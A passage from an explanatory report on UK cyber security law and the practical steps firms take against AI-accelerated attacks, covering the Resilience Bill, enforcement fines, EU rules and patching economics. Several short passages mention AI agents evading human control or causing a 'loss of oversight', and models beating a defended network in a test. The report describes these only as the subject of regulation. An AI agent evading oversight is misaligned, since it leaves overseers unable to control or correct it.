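| Companies Act 2006 | Company directors | Reasonable care, skill and diligence | None | No fine, but the company can sue the director |

The NIS Regulations cover the fewest firms. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists the essential services as energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, overseen by twelve regulators. Operators have to guard against power cuts and human error as well as hackers. But they have to report an incident only once it significantly disrupts the service, so a hospital that finds criminals in its network before they disrupt care may not yet have to tell its regulator.

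The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, applies to far more firms, because even a small firm usually has staff records and a customer list. Article 32 requires firms to consider the state of the art, the cost of protection and the risk to people. The standard therefore rises as attacks get better and defences get cheaper, even if the text stays the same. The article also requires firms to be able to restore personal data promptly after an incident. This makes backups close to a legal duty for most businesses, although a firm can pass Cyber Essentials without them.

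The UK GDPR protects personal data, but an attack can ruin a company without touching much of it. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that attackers shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month and that the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the company and its suppliers going. Carmakers are not operators of essential services, so one that left its production systems badly protected but lost no personal data might well have broken no security law.

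In finance, the duty can also fall on individuals. A senior manager can be held personally responsible if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed move to a new IT system in 2018. That case did not involve a cyber attack, but the same test would apply after one.

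Directors of ordinary companies have a looser duty. Under section 174 of the Companies Act, they must take the care that a reasonably diligent person would take with the knowledge the job requires, plus any further knowledge they have themselves. A director who has read the April letter therefore can't easily plead ignorance of the threat. But directors owe this duty to the company, and companies rarely sue their own boards. No well-known English judgment has held directors liable for failing to prevent a cyber attack.

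Listed companies also follow the UK Corporate Governance Code or explain why they don't. Under Provision 29, boards should declare each year whether their most important controls work. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the regulator responsible for the code has confirmed that this declaration does not require a board to guarantee cyber security.

The next table applies these laws to the requests in the April letter:

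| Request | Nearest existing duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss cyber risk at the board | Directors' duty of care, with no set frequency | All company directors |
| Plan and rehearse for an incident | Restore personal data promptly and test security regularly; limit disruption to essential services | Firms with personal data; operators |
| Cyber Essentials | Comparable protection for personal data, but no certificate | Firms with personal data |
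| Cyber Essentials for suppliers | Use only suppliers that give sufficient guarantees for personal data | Firms whose suppliers process such data for them |
| Cyber Assessment Framework | Appropriate security, judged partly by the Framework | Operators, and increasingly financial firms |
| NCSC advice | None in general, though regulators use it as a benchmark | – |
| Cyber Action Toolkit, insurance, Early Warning | None | – |

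### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Parliament has been working on a Bill to extend the NIS Regulations since well before Mythos. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) date its introduction to 12 November 2025. The House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and the Lords began examining it in detail on 1 September, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords then added a clause on AI agents, and Miller reports that MPs debated the Bill again, probably on 24 November. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street was still promising to add another amendment and then pass the Bill. At the start of December, therefore, the Bill was not yet law, and the two Houses were apparently still settling its text.

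The Bill would bring in four new groups:

- Medium and large data centres, which Ofcom would supervise.
- Medium and large managed service providers, the companies that run other firms' IT. Their regulator would be the Information Commission, the new name since 30 September of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) notes.
- Companies that control the electricity use of smart appliances, such as car chargers. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* puts the threshold at 300 megawatts.
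- Critical suppliers that a regulator singles out. In June 2024 an attack on a company that ran pathology tests for the NHS postponed over 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

Regulated organisations would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. They would also have to report attacks that could cause serious harm but have not yet done so, which would close the gap in the hospital example. Data centres, digital services and IT providers would have to tell customers likely to have been affected.

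A day is very little time to understand an attack. The law firm A&O Shearman warns in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) that early accounts "tend to harden into the record", and that mistakes by the AI tools investigators use can end up in reports to regulators. In its first notification, a firm should therefore clearly separate what it knows from what it is guessing.

The maximum penalty would rise too. The Bill as introduced in 2025 set it at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, whichever is higher, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. For serious breaches, the percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds £425 million, so a company with a turnover of £5 billion could be fined up to £200 million, compared with £17 million now. Firms should check these figures in the final Act, since both Houses have amended the Bill.

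Most of these duties won't apply immediately when the Bill becomes law. Data centre operators, for example, won't have to start filing 24-hour reports the next day. The UK government plans to bring in the new sectors, the reporting times and the rules on critical suppliers through secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under an Act. It has promised to consult first and to give firms time to adjust.

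### What ministers added in the autumn

The government kept proposing additions to the Bill as the threat changed. In August it suggested further measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). On 12 October it said it would explore ways to cover AI systems that evade human control, and to identify and report near misses (incidents that almost caused harm). *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) left the details for later discussion with parliamentarians, experts and operators.

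A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller finds it too weak. He describes it as a power to gather information after an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and points out that a firm that never monitored its agents had no oversight to lose. Firms would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller is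 chief technology officer of an AI security company, which could gain from stricter rules, but his complaint is fair. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

These two readings are closer than they look, because a power to demand information after an incident can apply in only a few circumstances and still cover foreign developers. The secondary legislation will probably decide how far it covers them.

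After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, 10 Downing Street also promised an amendment that would commit the government only to reviewing whether its own services should come under the new rules. Until ministers go further, they are asking private companies to accept legal duties, backed by fines, that the department does not have under those rules.

The National Cyber Action Plan had not been published by the start of December. It could announce funding, deadlines and consultations, but it can't oblige firms to do anything until Parliament or a regulator with the necessary powers turns it into rules. Firms that the Bill would cover should check whether the plan gives a timetable for the secondary legislation.

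### When a regulator "expects" something

Advice can acquire legal weight without becoming law, most directly when it comes through a regulator. Black, for example, tied Ofcom's expectations about the Cyber Assessment Framework to operators' existing security duties. Under the NIS Regulations, operators must "have regard to" relevant guidance from their regulator. This means they must consider it properly and need a good reason to depart from it, but they don't have to follow it exactly.

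Whether a two-page letter counts as guidance in this sense is debatable. Either way, Ofcom can ask an operator why its measures were appropriate, and an operator that recorded its reasons for departing from the Framework will be able to answer.

Financial regulators are making the link between advice and legal duty more explicit. On 23 November the Financial Conduct Authority, the PRA and the Bank of England began consulting on cyber guidance for banks, insurers, market infrastructures and some other firms. According to A&O Shearman, the guidance would contain no new rules but would shape how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps. The regulators also propose to use the Cyber Assessment Framework as a key benchmark. A bank would not break a rule merely by departing from the Framework, but its managers would have to show that their own approach was reasonable, which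 would be easier if they could point to an equally good alternative.

The duty to take reasonable steps is already law, but that guidance is still a proposal, so any claim about its effect on senior managers is a well-informed prediction.

### Official guidance in enforcement cases

The best-established way for advice to gain legal weight is through the ICO's penalty decisions. Tuckers, a firm of solicitors, lost control of sensitive court files in a ransomware attack in 2020. It had taken five months to install a patch for a known vulnerability, and its staff could log in remotely without multi-factor authentication. The ICO fined the firm £98,000. In its penalty notice, the ICO compared the patching delay with the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows. It also noted that Tuckers had failed a Cyber Essentials assessment ten months before the attack and had not fixed the problems.

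Tuckers had no legal duty to hold the certificate. But the ICO used the scheme to help decide what security was "appropriate", and the failed assessment showed that the firm had known about its weaknesses. A firm that fails certification and then does nothing may therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never applied. This is a reason to fix the problems rather than avoid the test, since ignorance of basic weaknesses is no defence either.

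Later cases involved larger fines and more than basic security failures. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced, an IT supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million after attackers got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication. It was the ICO's first fine for a company that handled data on behalf of others, so managed service providers already risk fines before the Bill covers them. The ICO had planned to fine Advanced about £6 million but reduced the amount, partly because the company had cooperated with the NCSC after the attack.

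In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Capita, an outsourcing company, £14 million over the theft of 6.6 million people's data. Capita's systems raised an alarm within ten minutes, but its staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. Neither the April letter nor Cyber Essentials asks for constant monitoring. A company that holds millions of records could therefore follow the letter in full and still fall short of its duty under the UK GDPR.

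These decisions bind only the firms concerned, and firms can appeal to a tribunal. Still, they establish that official security advice counts as evidence of what the law requires. The regulator could probably quote the April letter in the same way, as proof that a firm had been warned about AI. That prediction will take a while to test, because the Advanced and Capita decisions each came more than two and a half years after the attack. At the same pace, a decision about an attack in the summer of 2026 would appear in early 2029.

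### Lawsuits, contracts and insurance

To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to show that the firm owed a duty of care, as well as that the harm was foreseeable. Lawyers sometimes suggest that a firm which ignored government warnings would be negligent because the warnings made an attack foreseeable, but this leaves out the duty of care. In 2021 the High Court threw out a customer's negligence claim against DSG Retail, the owner of Currys, after hackers had put malicious software on its tills. The judge saw no need for a separate duty of care where data protection law already applied. English courts are also reluctant to make one party pay for harm that another caused deliberately.

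The idea that a letter like the April one will expose British firms to negligence claims is largely speculation. For now, a customer has a better chance with a claim under data protection law, where a warning can help to show what security was appropriate.

American lawyers are more confident about their own courts. After the industry's open letter in August, the National Law Review argued that "reasonable safeguards" had become "a fast-moving target", and it expected more class actions. This is also a prediction, and class actions are much easier to bring in the United States than in England.

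Contracts create much more certain duties, because a firm that promises a security measure is bound to provide it. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that buyers and sellers of technology routinely negotiate security standards, incident reporting, audit rights and liability. If a supermarket's contract requires its haulier to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which ministers only recommended, the haulier has a duty to keep it and can lose the contract or owe damages if the certificate lapses. The letter's mild suggestion about suppliers could therefore create more binding obligations than any of its firmer requests. A small supplier should check its contracts before treating any request as optional.

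Insurance works in a similar way. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must present its risks fairly when it buys cover. Suppose it states that all staff use multi-factor authentication when only some do. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse to pay anything. If it was an honest mistake and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer can pay in the same proportion as the premium:

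payment = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged)

A firm that paid a £6,000 premium when it should have paid £10,000 would receive only £120,000 of a £200,000 claim. Insurers do check what firms tell them. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. The person who fills in the insurance form should therefore ask the security team before answering.

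### How the EU does it

Two EU laws go further than current UK law. NIS2 replaced the directive on which Britain based its NIS Regulations, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance.

| | UK Bill | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not yet law at the start of December 2026 | EU countries had to adopt it by October 2024 | In force across the EU since January 2025 |
| Who it covers | Essential services, data centres, IT providers, critical suppliers | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Financial firms, with EU oversight of their critical IT suppliers |
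| First report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours after the firm classes an incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovery |
| Fuller report | 72 hours | 72 hours, with a final report within a month | 72 hours after the first, with a final report a month later |
| Maximum fine | £17 million or 4% of turnover, as introduced | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations | Each country decides |

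NIS2 covers carmakers and large food producers, but the UK Bill does not, even though attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks and Spencer did much to bring the subject to ministers' attention. A British company with a factory in Germany may therefore have a legal duty there to do what UK ministers only recommend. The omission drew questions in Parliament, which lists a July letter from a minister explaining to MPs why the food sector is not in scope.

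The EU also addresses boards more directly. Under NIS2, directors must approve and oversee security measures and take training. National law must allow authorities to hold them liable if the organisation breaks the rules. British peers have debated similar liability, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

A third law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the companies that make vulnerable products, a group that nearly every government letter left out. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning about it, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. From December 2027, the products will also have to meet security requirements. British software makers will have to comply to sell in the EU.

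### Laws for AI developers

A few laws bind the companies that build the models. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Italy has added criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI systems, according to Mondaq. Britain has no comparable law in force and gives developers advice, as it does other businesses. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told developers not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, thinks the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country (IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

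### Should governments advise or regulate?

The main argument for advice is speed. The April letter took days, while the Bill had still not become law more than a year after its introduction. Advice is also easy to revise. If Parliament had written a 14-day patching deadline into law in 2025, it would have looked dated by December 2026, when the NCSC wanted firms to deal with some weaknesses within hours.

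Publishing a letter quickly does not necessarily protect anyone quickly. Parliament can also move fast when a suitable Bill is already before it. The government's AI amendment took about five weeks to get from the Lords to a debate among MPs. The Bill would let ministers update security requirements through secondary legislation, which should shorten the delay further. The UK GDPR avoids outdated rules by requiring appropriate security and leaving the details to guidance.

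Advice also reaches firms that no security regulator supervises, which is an advantage over the NIS Regulations. A law can apply just as widely, as the UK GDPR does by covering nearly every business in the country, but regulators can't easily check that many firms. The ICO mostly learns about poor security after a breach.

A letter costs the government almost nothing and lets firms choose the measures that suit them. But some of the cost of poor security falls on other people, and a firm deciding for itself has little reason to count it. Suppose a measure costs £2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a shutdown by one percentage point. If a shutdown would cost the company £100 million, the measure saves it £1 million a year on average, so the company declines. If suppliers and customers would lose another £150 million, though, the total saving is £2.5 million a year, and the measure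 is worth buying. A letter can inform the company about its own risk but can't make it pay to reduce the risk to others.

This is also the best argument for rules. They can make firms take account of the harm to others, and they stop a careless company from undercutting a careful one. The UK government estimates that the Bill would cost less than £150 million a year and that cyber attacks cost UK businesses £14.7 billion a year, so the Bill would pay for itself if it prevented about 1% of those losses. That may be harder than it sounds, because many of the losses fall on firms the Bill doesn't cover.

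Critics of regulation reply that a legal duty does not by itself make a network safer. The security company NCC Group has questioned whether the Bill's requirements will "translate into measurable improvements", according to IT Pro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. NCC Group sells security services, so it has little reason to oppose firms spending more on them. The government's 2020 review found that the NIS Regulations were raising standards but that different sectors applied them inconsistently. Regulators have struggled to recover the cost of supervision, and the Bill should help by letting them charge the firms they oversee.

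Imposing the same duties on every firm can also be unfair, since an audit that a bank can easily afford could take up much of a small firm's budget. The usual answer is to exempt small firms or require only proportionate measures, as the NIS Regulations and the UK GDPR do. Either approach makes the law narrower or vaguer, so firms then need advice on how it applies to them.

The main choice is whether to back the advice with a legal duty. Banks and operators of essential services already have one, and any firm has one for the personal data it holds. Large companies outside the regulated sectors have no broader duty, yet their factories, warehouses and ordering systems can stop for weeks at great cost to other businesses. A general duty on those companies to protect the systems that others depend on would be easier to justify than a new rule for every small shop.

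## Acting on a letter, step by step

A firm that wants to act on a letter needs to decide which systems to deal with first. Kendall and Jarvis gave little help with this in April, but the NCSC has since published two sets of advice that come close to a work plan. On 1 May its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers weaknesses that software makers have left in their products for years. On 1 December Peter Haigh added seven steps, prompted by the Zero Energy test.

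Both men start with the systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. Whitehouse wanted security teams to start at the edge of the network and work inwards, through cloud services to the firm's on-site machines, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. Teams that can't update everything should update the exposed systems first, then critical security systems. This order makes sense because anyone on the internet can try to exploit a flaw in a public website, whereas an attacker usually has to break in before using a flaw in the payroll server behind it.

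### Put one director in charge

The Cyber Governance Code asks for a named executive, but the firm still has to choose one. The head of IT knows the systems best but would be judging their own department's work. A finance director can approve spending but may not know what happens in the warehouse when a server stops. An operations director is often the best choice, because most of the hard decisions involve interrupting other people's work.

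Whoever takes the job needs the authority to spend money and to stop a system during working hours. The technology news site The Stack reports that the NCSC's 2024 guidance on vulnerabilities calls it "a senior-level risk decision" to skip an update for lack of staff time or fear of incompatibility. The business, not the security team, should own that risk.

The director should also decide in advance what staff may do without asking, since an attack may well come at night. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2026) lets the department's vulnerability teams block an attack on their own authority when they have reliable intelligence about a serious threat. A senior person has to decide if an automated response would go beyond its approved limits or if confidence is low.

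A good first question for the new director, from NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, is whether the firm has a programme for managing vulnerabilities and whether that programme needs to change. A few months later, the board can check that the director is really in charge, and not just named in the minutes, by asking what they last approved, refused or paid for.

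### List the systems and their owners

Haigh asked organisations to know which services they have connected and who owns each one. A firm can list these by hand or buy a tool that scans its network. A handwritten list is cheap and can record what each system is for, but it will omit any system that everyone has forgotten. A scanner can find those systems but not who is responsible for them. Most firms need both, and a scan from outside the network is a good place to start because it shows roughly what an attacker would see.

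For each system, the firm should write down its owner, who installs its updates, whether the internet can reach it, when the maker's support ends, and how long the business could manage without it. Firms can easily be wrong about who installs the updates. In October 2026 the NCSC warned of two critical flaws in PHP, software that many websites run on. LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* reports a warning from the security company Wordfence that automatic updates to WordPress, the popular website-building software, would not install the PHP fix. Many owners probably assumed that these updates would protect them. Wordfence told owners to find out who updates the software on their servers, which a firm with a good list would already have known.

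Cyber Essentials does not make an asset list a separate requirement, though the NCSC says in the scheme's rules that good asset management can help with all five controls. It adds that this does not mean "making lists or databases that are never used". To check whether the firm uses its list, a director can pick three addresses from a fresh scan and look them up in it, which takes a few minutes. If one is missing, or its listed owner left last year, the firm probably made the list for an auditor and does not use it.

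### Take systems off the internet

The next step is to ask why each system on the list needs to be reachable from the internet. Haigh advised removing internet access wherever a service doesn't need it, and putting the remaining services behind an identity check or a corporate VPN (an encrypted connection that staff must log in to before reaching them).

Disconnecting a system completely is the safest option and often the cheapest. It suits old test sites and forgotten file servers. A VPN suits systems that staff use from home but customers never see. For systems that must stay public, the firm can at least hide the administration page and, where it makes sense, accept connections only from certain addresses or countries.

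Attackers also target VPNs and other products that guard a network. Google counted 33 zero-days in business technology that attackers exploited in 2024, and 20 of them were in security and networking products, according to Ramirez (2026), in *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave*. Moving ten systems behind a VPN still helps, since the firm then has one entrance to defend instead of ten, but the firm has to patch the VPN first. DWP also puts fixes for VPN gateways and firewalls ahead of fixes for internal machines.

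It is easy to mistakenly report this step as done. A web team may delete the link to an old customer portal and report the portal closed while the page still works for anyone who knows the address. Only another scan from outside will show whether the portal is gone.

### Patch faster without breaking things

Haigh's "hours, not days" is far stricter than the 14 days Cyber Essentials allows. Adkins, in *How quickly should you install security updates?*, takes this to apply to internet-facing systems. That is the sensible reading, since Haigh gave the advice right after his points on internet access and connected systems.

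The gap between the two exists partly because each requires something different of the firm. The certificate requires the maker's fix or another change that the maker has approved. Haigh used the word "addressing", which can also mean blocking an attacker's route, for instance with a firewall rule, or disconnecting the system until the fix is ready. Two government departments already set separate deadlines for blocking and fixing. One is the Department for Education (DfE), whose *Vulnerability management policy* gives teams 24 hours to reduce a critical risk and 14 days to remove it.

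| Source | Applies to | Reduce the risk | Install the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Critical and high-risk flaws | No deadline | 14 days |
| NCSC guidance, 2024 | Routine updates to internet-facing systems | No deadline | 5 days |
| NCSC guidance, 2024 | Routine updates to operating systems and applications | No deadline | 7 days |
| DfE | Critical flaws | 24 hours | 14 days |
| DWP, systems with automated monitoring | Critical flaws | 12 hours | 5 days |
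| DWP, older systems and suppliers outside that monitoring | Critical flaws | No deadline | 7 days |
| NCSC, December 2026 | Internet-connected systems | Hours | No separate deadline |

DWP's deadlines for critical flaws are stricter than the certificate's, although older systems and outside suppliers get the same 14 days for high-risk flaws. These are the department's requirements and don't show whether its staff meet them. The department published them five months before the November attack, which may have been unrelated to patching.

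The usual reason for waiting is that updates sometimes break things. The head of security at a records company complains in TechRadar's *Cyber Essentials is no longer a tick-box exercise* that teams struggle to patch regularly without disrupting live services. A firm has several ways to deal with this:

- Automatic updates need the least work and are right for most laptops, phones and browsers. A few will cause trouble, but a broken laptop rarely stops a business.
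- Hot patching fixes a program while it runs, so nobody has to restart the machine. Whitehouse recommended it wherever the maker offers it. Microsoft made it the default in May 2026 for eligible devices that organisations manage through its Intune service, according to NHS Digital.
- A staged rollout starts with a few machines and continues if they still work. It catches most bad updates and costs a day or so.
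- Full testing on a copy of the live system is the most careful method and the slowest. It suits payment systems and factory controls, and the firm can block the attacker's route while it tests.

DWP combines the last two. Its staff test manual patches, create a restore point and then install in stages, though they may skip the stages in an emergency. Automated changes must reverse themselves if they seriously damage a service. A firm that can undo an update in ten minutes needs to do much less testing before installing it.

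When updates arrive faster than staff can install them, staff have to choose which to install first. Whitehouse suggested using the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation system (SSVC), a set of questions such as whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can reach the system, and how much harm they could do. Staff use the answers to decide whether to act immediately, soon or at the next routine update. This is better than sorting by severity score alone, since a flaw with a high score can wait if it is on an isolated machine.

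Sometimes there is no fix to install. In the PHP case, the developers announced that fixes would arrive on 21 October, and attacks began before then. Cloudflare, which shields many websites from attacks, blocked what it could, but its chief technology officer called this "a STOPGAP only". The NCSC told organisations to consider going offline if they could not deal with the flaws at once. Each owner should decide whether to do so before the next warning arrives, since a day offline would lose an online shop its sales for that day but do almost no harm to a charity with a website full of old newsletters.

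Staff can also easily improve patching figures without patching anything, by starting the clock when a manager approves an update instead of when the maker releases it, or by leaving out laptops that have stopped reporting. The firms that updated only the devices under test improved their results in a similar way, and IASME now also forbids firms to change their questionnaire answers once testing for the Plus certificate begins. The board should therefore ask for the age of the oldest unfixed critical flaw on any internet-facing system, because an average can hide one server that has gone unpatched for months.

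### An invented example

Imagine a firm of 400 people that faces 30 critical flaws a year on its internet-facing systems. The firm and all its figures are invented. One flaw that stays open for one day counts as one flaw-day, so the yearly exposure is:

flaw-days = number of flaws × days until the fix

If the firm installs each fix after 14 days, as Cyber Essentials allows, it has 30 flaws × 14 days = 420 flaw-days. If it installs each fix after 2 days, it has 60. If it also takes half the systems off the internet, that leaves 15 flaws to count and 30 flaw-days, 93% fewer than the original 420.

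The calculation assumes that the maker releases a fix on the day it publishes each flaw, that attackers can use the flaw from that day, and that all flaws are equally dangerous. It also assumes that the flaws are spread evenly across the systems, so disconnecting half the systems removes half the flaws. Neglected systems probably have more than their share, so a firm that disconnects those first will do better than the example suggests. If the flaws also arrive evenly through the year, there is a new one about every 12 days. A firm that takes 14 days to fix each one then always has at least one critical flaw open, even though it meets the certificate's deadline every time.

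The assumption about attackers matters most. Some flaws take them a while to exploit, and others they find before the maker does. Clubic's *Dette technique et IA* (2026) cites a Google figure of minus seven days for the average time to exploitation, which means that attacks began a week before the fix came out. That average presumably covers only flaws that attackers actually used, so it overstates the danger from a typical one. The table shows how much the timing changes the result:

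| Attackers can use each flaw | Fix after 14 days | Fix after 2 days | Fix after 2 days, half the systems offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 days after publication | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| From the day of publication | 420 | 60 | 30 |
| From 7 days before publication | 630 | 270 | 135 |

Fast patching works very well against attackers who wait for publication, but it removes only 57% of the exposure to those who don't, because customers can't install a fix that doesn't exist yet. Taking systems offline halves the exposure in both cases. A firm that expects AI to produce more zero-days should therefore put more effort into disconnecting systems than the middle row alone suggests.

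The same firm can work out when to test an update before installing it. Suppose five days of testing lower the chance that an update causes an outage from 2% to 1%, and an outage costs £50,000. Testing then saves an average of £500 per update. But suppose each day a flaw stays unfixed also carries a 0.02% chance of a break-in that costs £1 million, for an average loss of £200 a day. Waiting five days then costs £1,000, which is more than testing saves, so the firm should install the update at once. On an internal system where a break-in is ten times less likely, waiting costs £100, so the firm should test first.

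The firm can also use these figures to set a budget for faster patching. Going from 420 flaw-days to 60 saves £72,000 a year. If the firm skips all testing to get there, the extra outages cost 30 × £500 = £15,000, which leaves up to £57,000 to spend. A real firm would have to guess the chance of a break-in, and the result depends heavily on that guess. But even a rough estimate gives the security manager and the finance director something more definite to discuss than whether the threat is serious.

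### Isolate or retire old equipment

Faster patching doesn't help a system whose maker has stopped producing patches. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC advised in May that such systems be brought back into support or replaced. Haigh's December steps add the option of disconnecting them.

Paying the maker for extended support, if it's available, is the least disruptive choice, but the firm has to pay every year and the machine keeps getting older. Replacement solves the problem, though it may take years if the software controls a production line. Isolation is the usual compromise. The old machine keeps running without internet access, and only a few named people or systems can connect to it. DWP also requires strict identity checks on the systems that communicate with old equipment, since an attacker who can't reach a machine directly will try to get in through those systems.

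Leaving an old system without updates is occasionally reasonable. The Stack reports that the NCSC called it "perfectly rational" not to update a system that is about to go out of service and has a hard-to-reach flaw, as long as the firm goes ahead with the removal. But the removal date may slip without anyone revisiting the decision. DWP guards against this by having a named person accept the risk, with a review every three months. The acceptance lapses at once if attackers start using the flaw.

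A retirement date that has moved twice usually means that the plan has no funding. The old machine may also be less isolated than the firm believes. Staff may have disconnected it from the internet but still carry files to it from an office computer, or left a connection open for the engineer who services it. Someone should try to reach the machine from an ordinary laptop, and ask the people who use it every day how they get data in and out.

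### Protect administrator accounts

An administrator's account can change settings, create users and switch off security tools, so an attacker who takes one over needs few other flaws to exploit. In December, Haigh recommended protecting these accounts and using passkeys. A passkey is a secret that stays on the user's device and works only with the genuine website. A fake login page can trick someone into typing a password and a code from their phone, but it can't collect a passkey. Adding a code is still much better than using a password alone, and some older systems accept nothing stronger.

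The firm also has to decide which computers administrators use. Cyber Essentials requires a separate account for administration but lets people use it on their everyday laptop. In May, Whitehouse recommended privileged access workstations, which are computers that staff use only for administration. With this setup, an administrator who opens a malicious attachment on the everyday laptop doesn't also give the attacker administrator access to the network. A second computer for each administrator costs money and annoys people, but a firm of 400 may need only a handful. The defence can still fail, as the models in the Zero Energy test beat a network that had a privileged access workstation.

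Software and outside suppliers can hold administrator rights too. A backup program, an AI agent or an IT company may have a more powerful account than any employee, often with a password that nobody has changed in years. Under the Cyber Essentials rules, the assessment covers accounts that belong to the firm, even if a supplier uses them. It does not cover computers that the supplier owns, so the firm has to ask separately how the supplier protects the ones its technicians work on.

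Many companies can truthfully say they use multi-factor authentication and still be vulnerable. TechRadar notes that firms often have it on their VPN and Microsoft 365 but not on administration pages and outside services. The director should ask for a list of every administrator account, with its owner, last login and login method. The list tends to quickly reveal shared accounts, former employees' accounts and exceptions that were meant to be temporary.

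### Watch for intruders

Some attackers will get in anyway, so Haigh asked firms to monitor their systems continuously and respond quickly to anything suspicious. Monitoring includes looking for indicators of compromise, the traces that known attacks leave, such as a connection to a criminal's server.

A firm can monitor its network around the clock with its own staff, but keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes four and a half full-time employees, or about six allowing for holidays and sick leave. Few firms of 400 people can justify that. Most will do better with a managed detection service, whose analysts watch many customers' networks at once. However, these analysts don't know the business, so they may not realise that an unusual midnight login is the firm's auditor working in Singapore.

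The cheapest option is to use the alerts built into existing software and join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro. Every firm should do at least this, but someone has to read the alerts, and Early Warning often can't help until there are already signs of a compromise.

Buying detection is pointless if nobody is allowed to act on what it finds. DWP has four levels of automatic response: inform someone, remind them of a deadline, prepare a block for a human to approve, or block at once under prior approval. A firm can set similar levels for an outside provider, for example by letting it disconnect any laptop without asking but requiring a phone call before it touches the ordering system. AI may make some of this cheaper, but the firm still has to give permission to act. AISI's *Harnessing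 frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats.

The best check is a harmless drill outside working hours, such as on a Saturday night. Someone with permission triggers a test alert and times how long it takes for a person to disconnect the device. If the alert is still in a shared mailbox on Monday morning, the firm has detection software but nobody watching its alerts over the weekend.

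### Test the backups and the incident plan

Haigh wanted organisations to be able to isolate and restore systems while keeping critical services going, which takes tested backups and practice. Automatic cloud backup is the most reliable way to have a recent copy, because nobody has to remember to make one. But an intruder with an administrator's account may be able to delete that copy too. The intruder can't reach an external disk if someone unplugs it after each backup, as the NCSC advises. It makes sense to keep both kinds of backup, or a cloud copy that even the firm's own administrators can't delete for a set period.

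Restoring a whole system from backup shows whether the firm could reopen and how soon, while restoring a single file shows only that the backup contains something. Copying 20 terabytes back over a one-gigabit connection takes at least 44 hours, not counting the time to check the data or repair a login system. A director who has promised customers a recovery within a day should know how long a full restore takes before an attack happens.

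Discussing the incident plan around a table is easy to arrange and good at revealing disagreements, such as who may shut the factory or whether to pay a ransom. A live exercise, in which staff work without a system for an afternoon, is more disruptive but reveals what people forgot to mention. A firm that has never rehearsed should start with the discussion. The plan also needs the deadlines for reporting to regulators and customers, so that nobody has to look them up during an incident.

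Green ticks on a backup report show only that the copying finished, so the director should ask when the last full restoration was done and how many hours it took. The director should also ask where the incident plan is kept. If the plan and everyone's phone numbers are stored only on the company network, staff won't be able to get to them when an attack takes the network down.

### Press suppliers

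In May the NCSC told larger organisations to check that their suppliers, including the sources of their open-source software, were ready for the patch wave. Few firms seem likely to have done so. The government's 2026 breaches survey found that only 6% of businesses had assessed the risks in their wider supply chain, according to Black Kite, which sells supplier monitoring and so has a commercial interest in a low figure.

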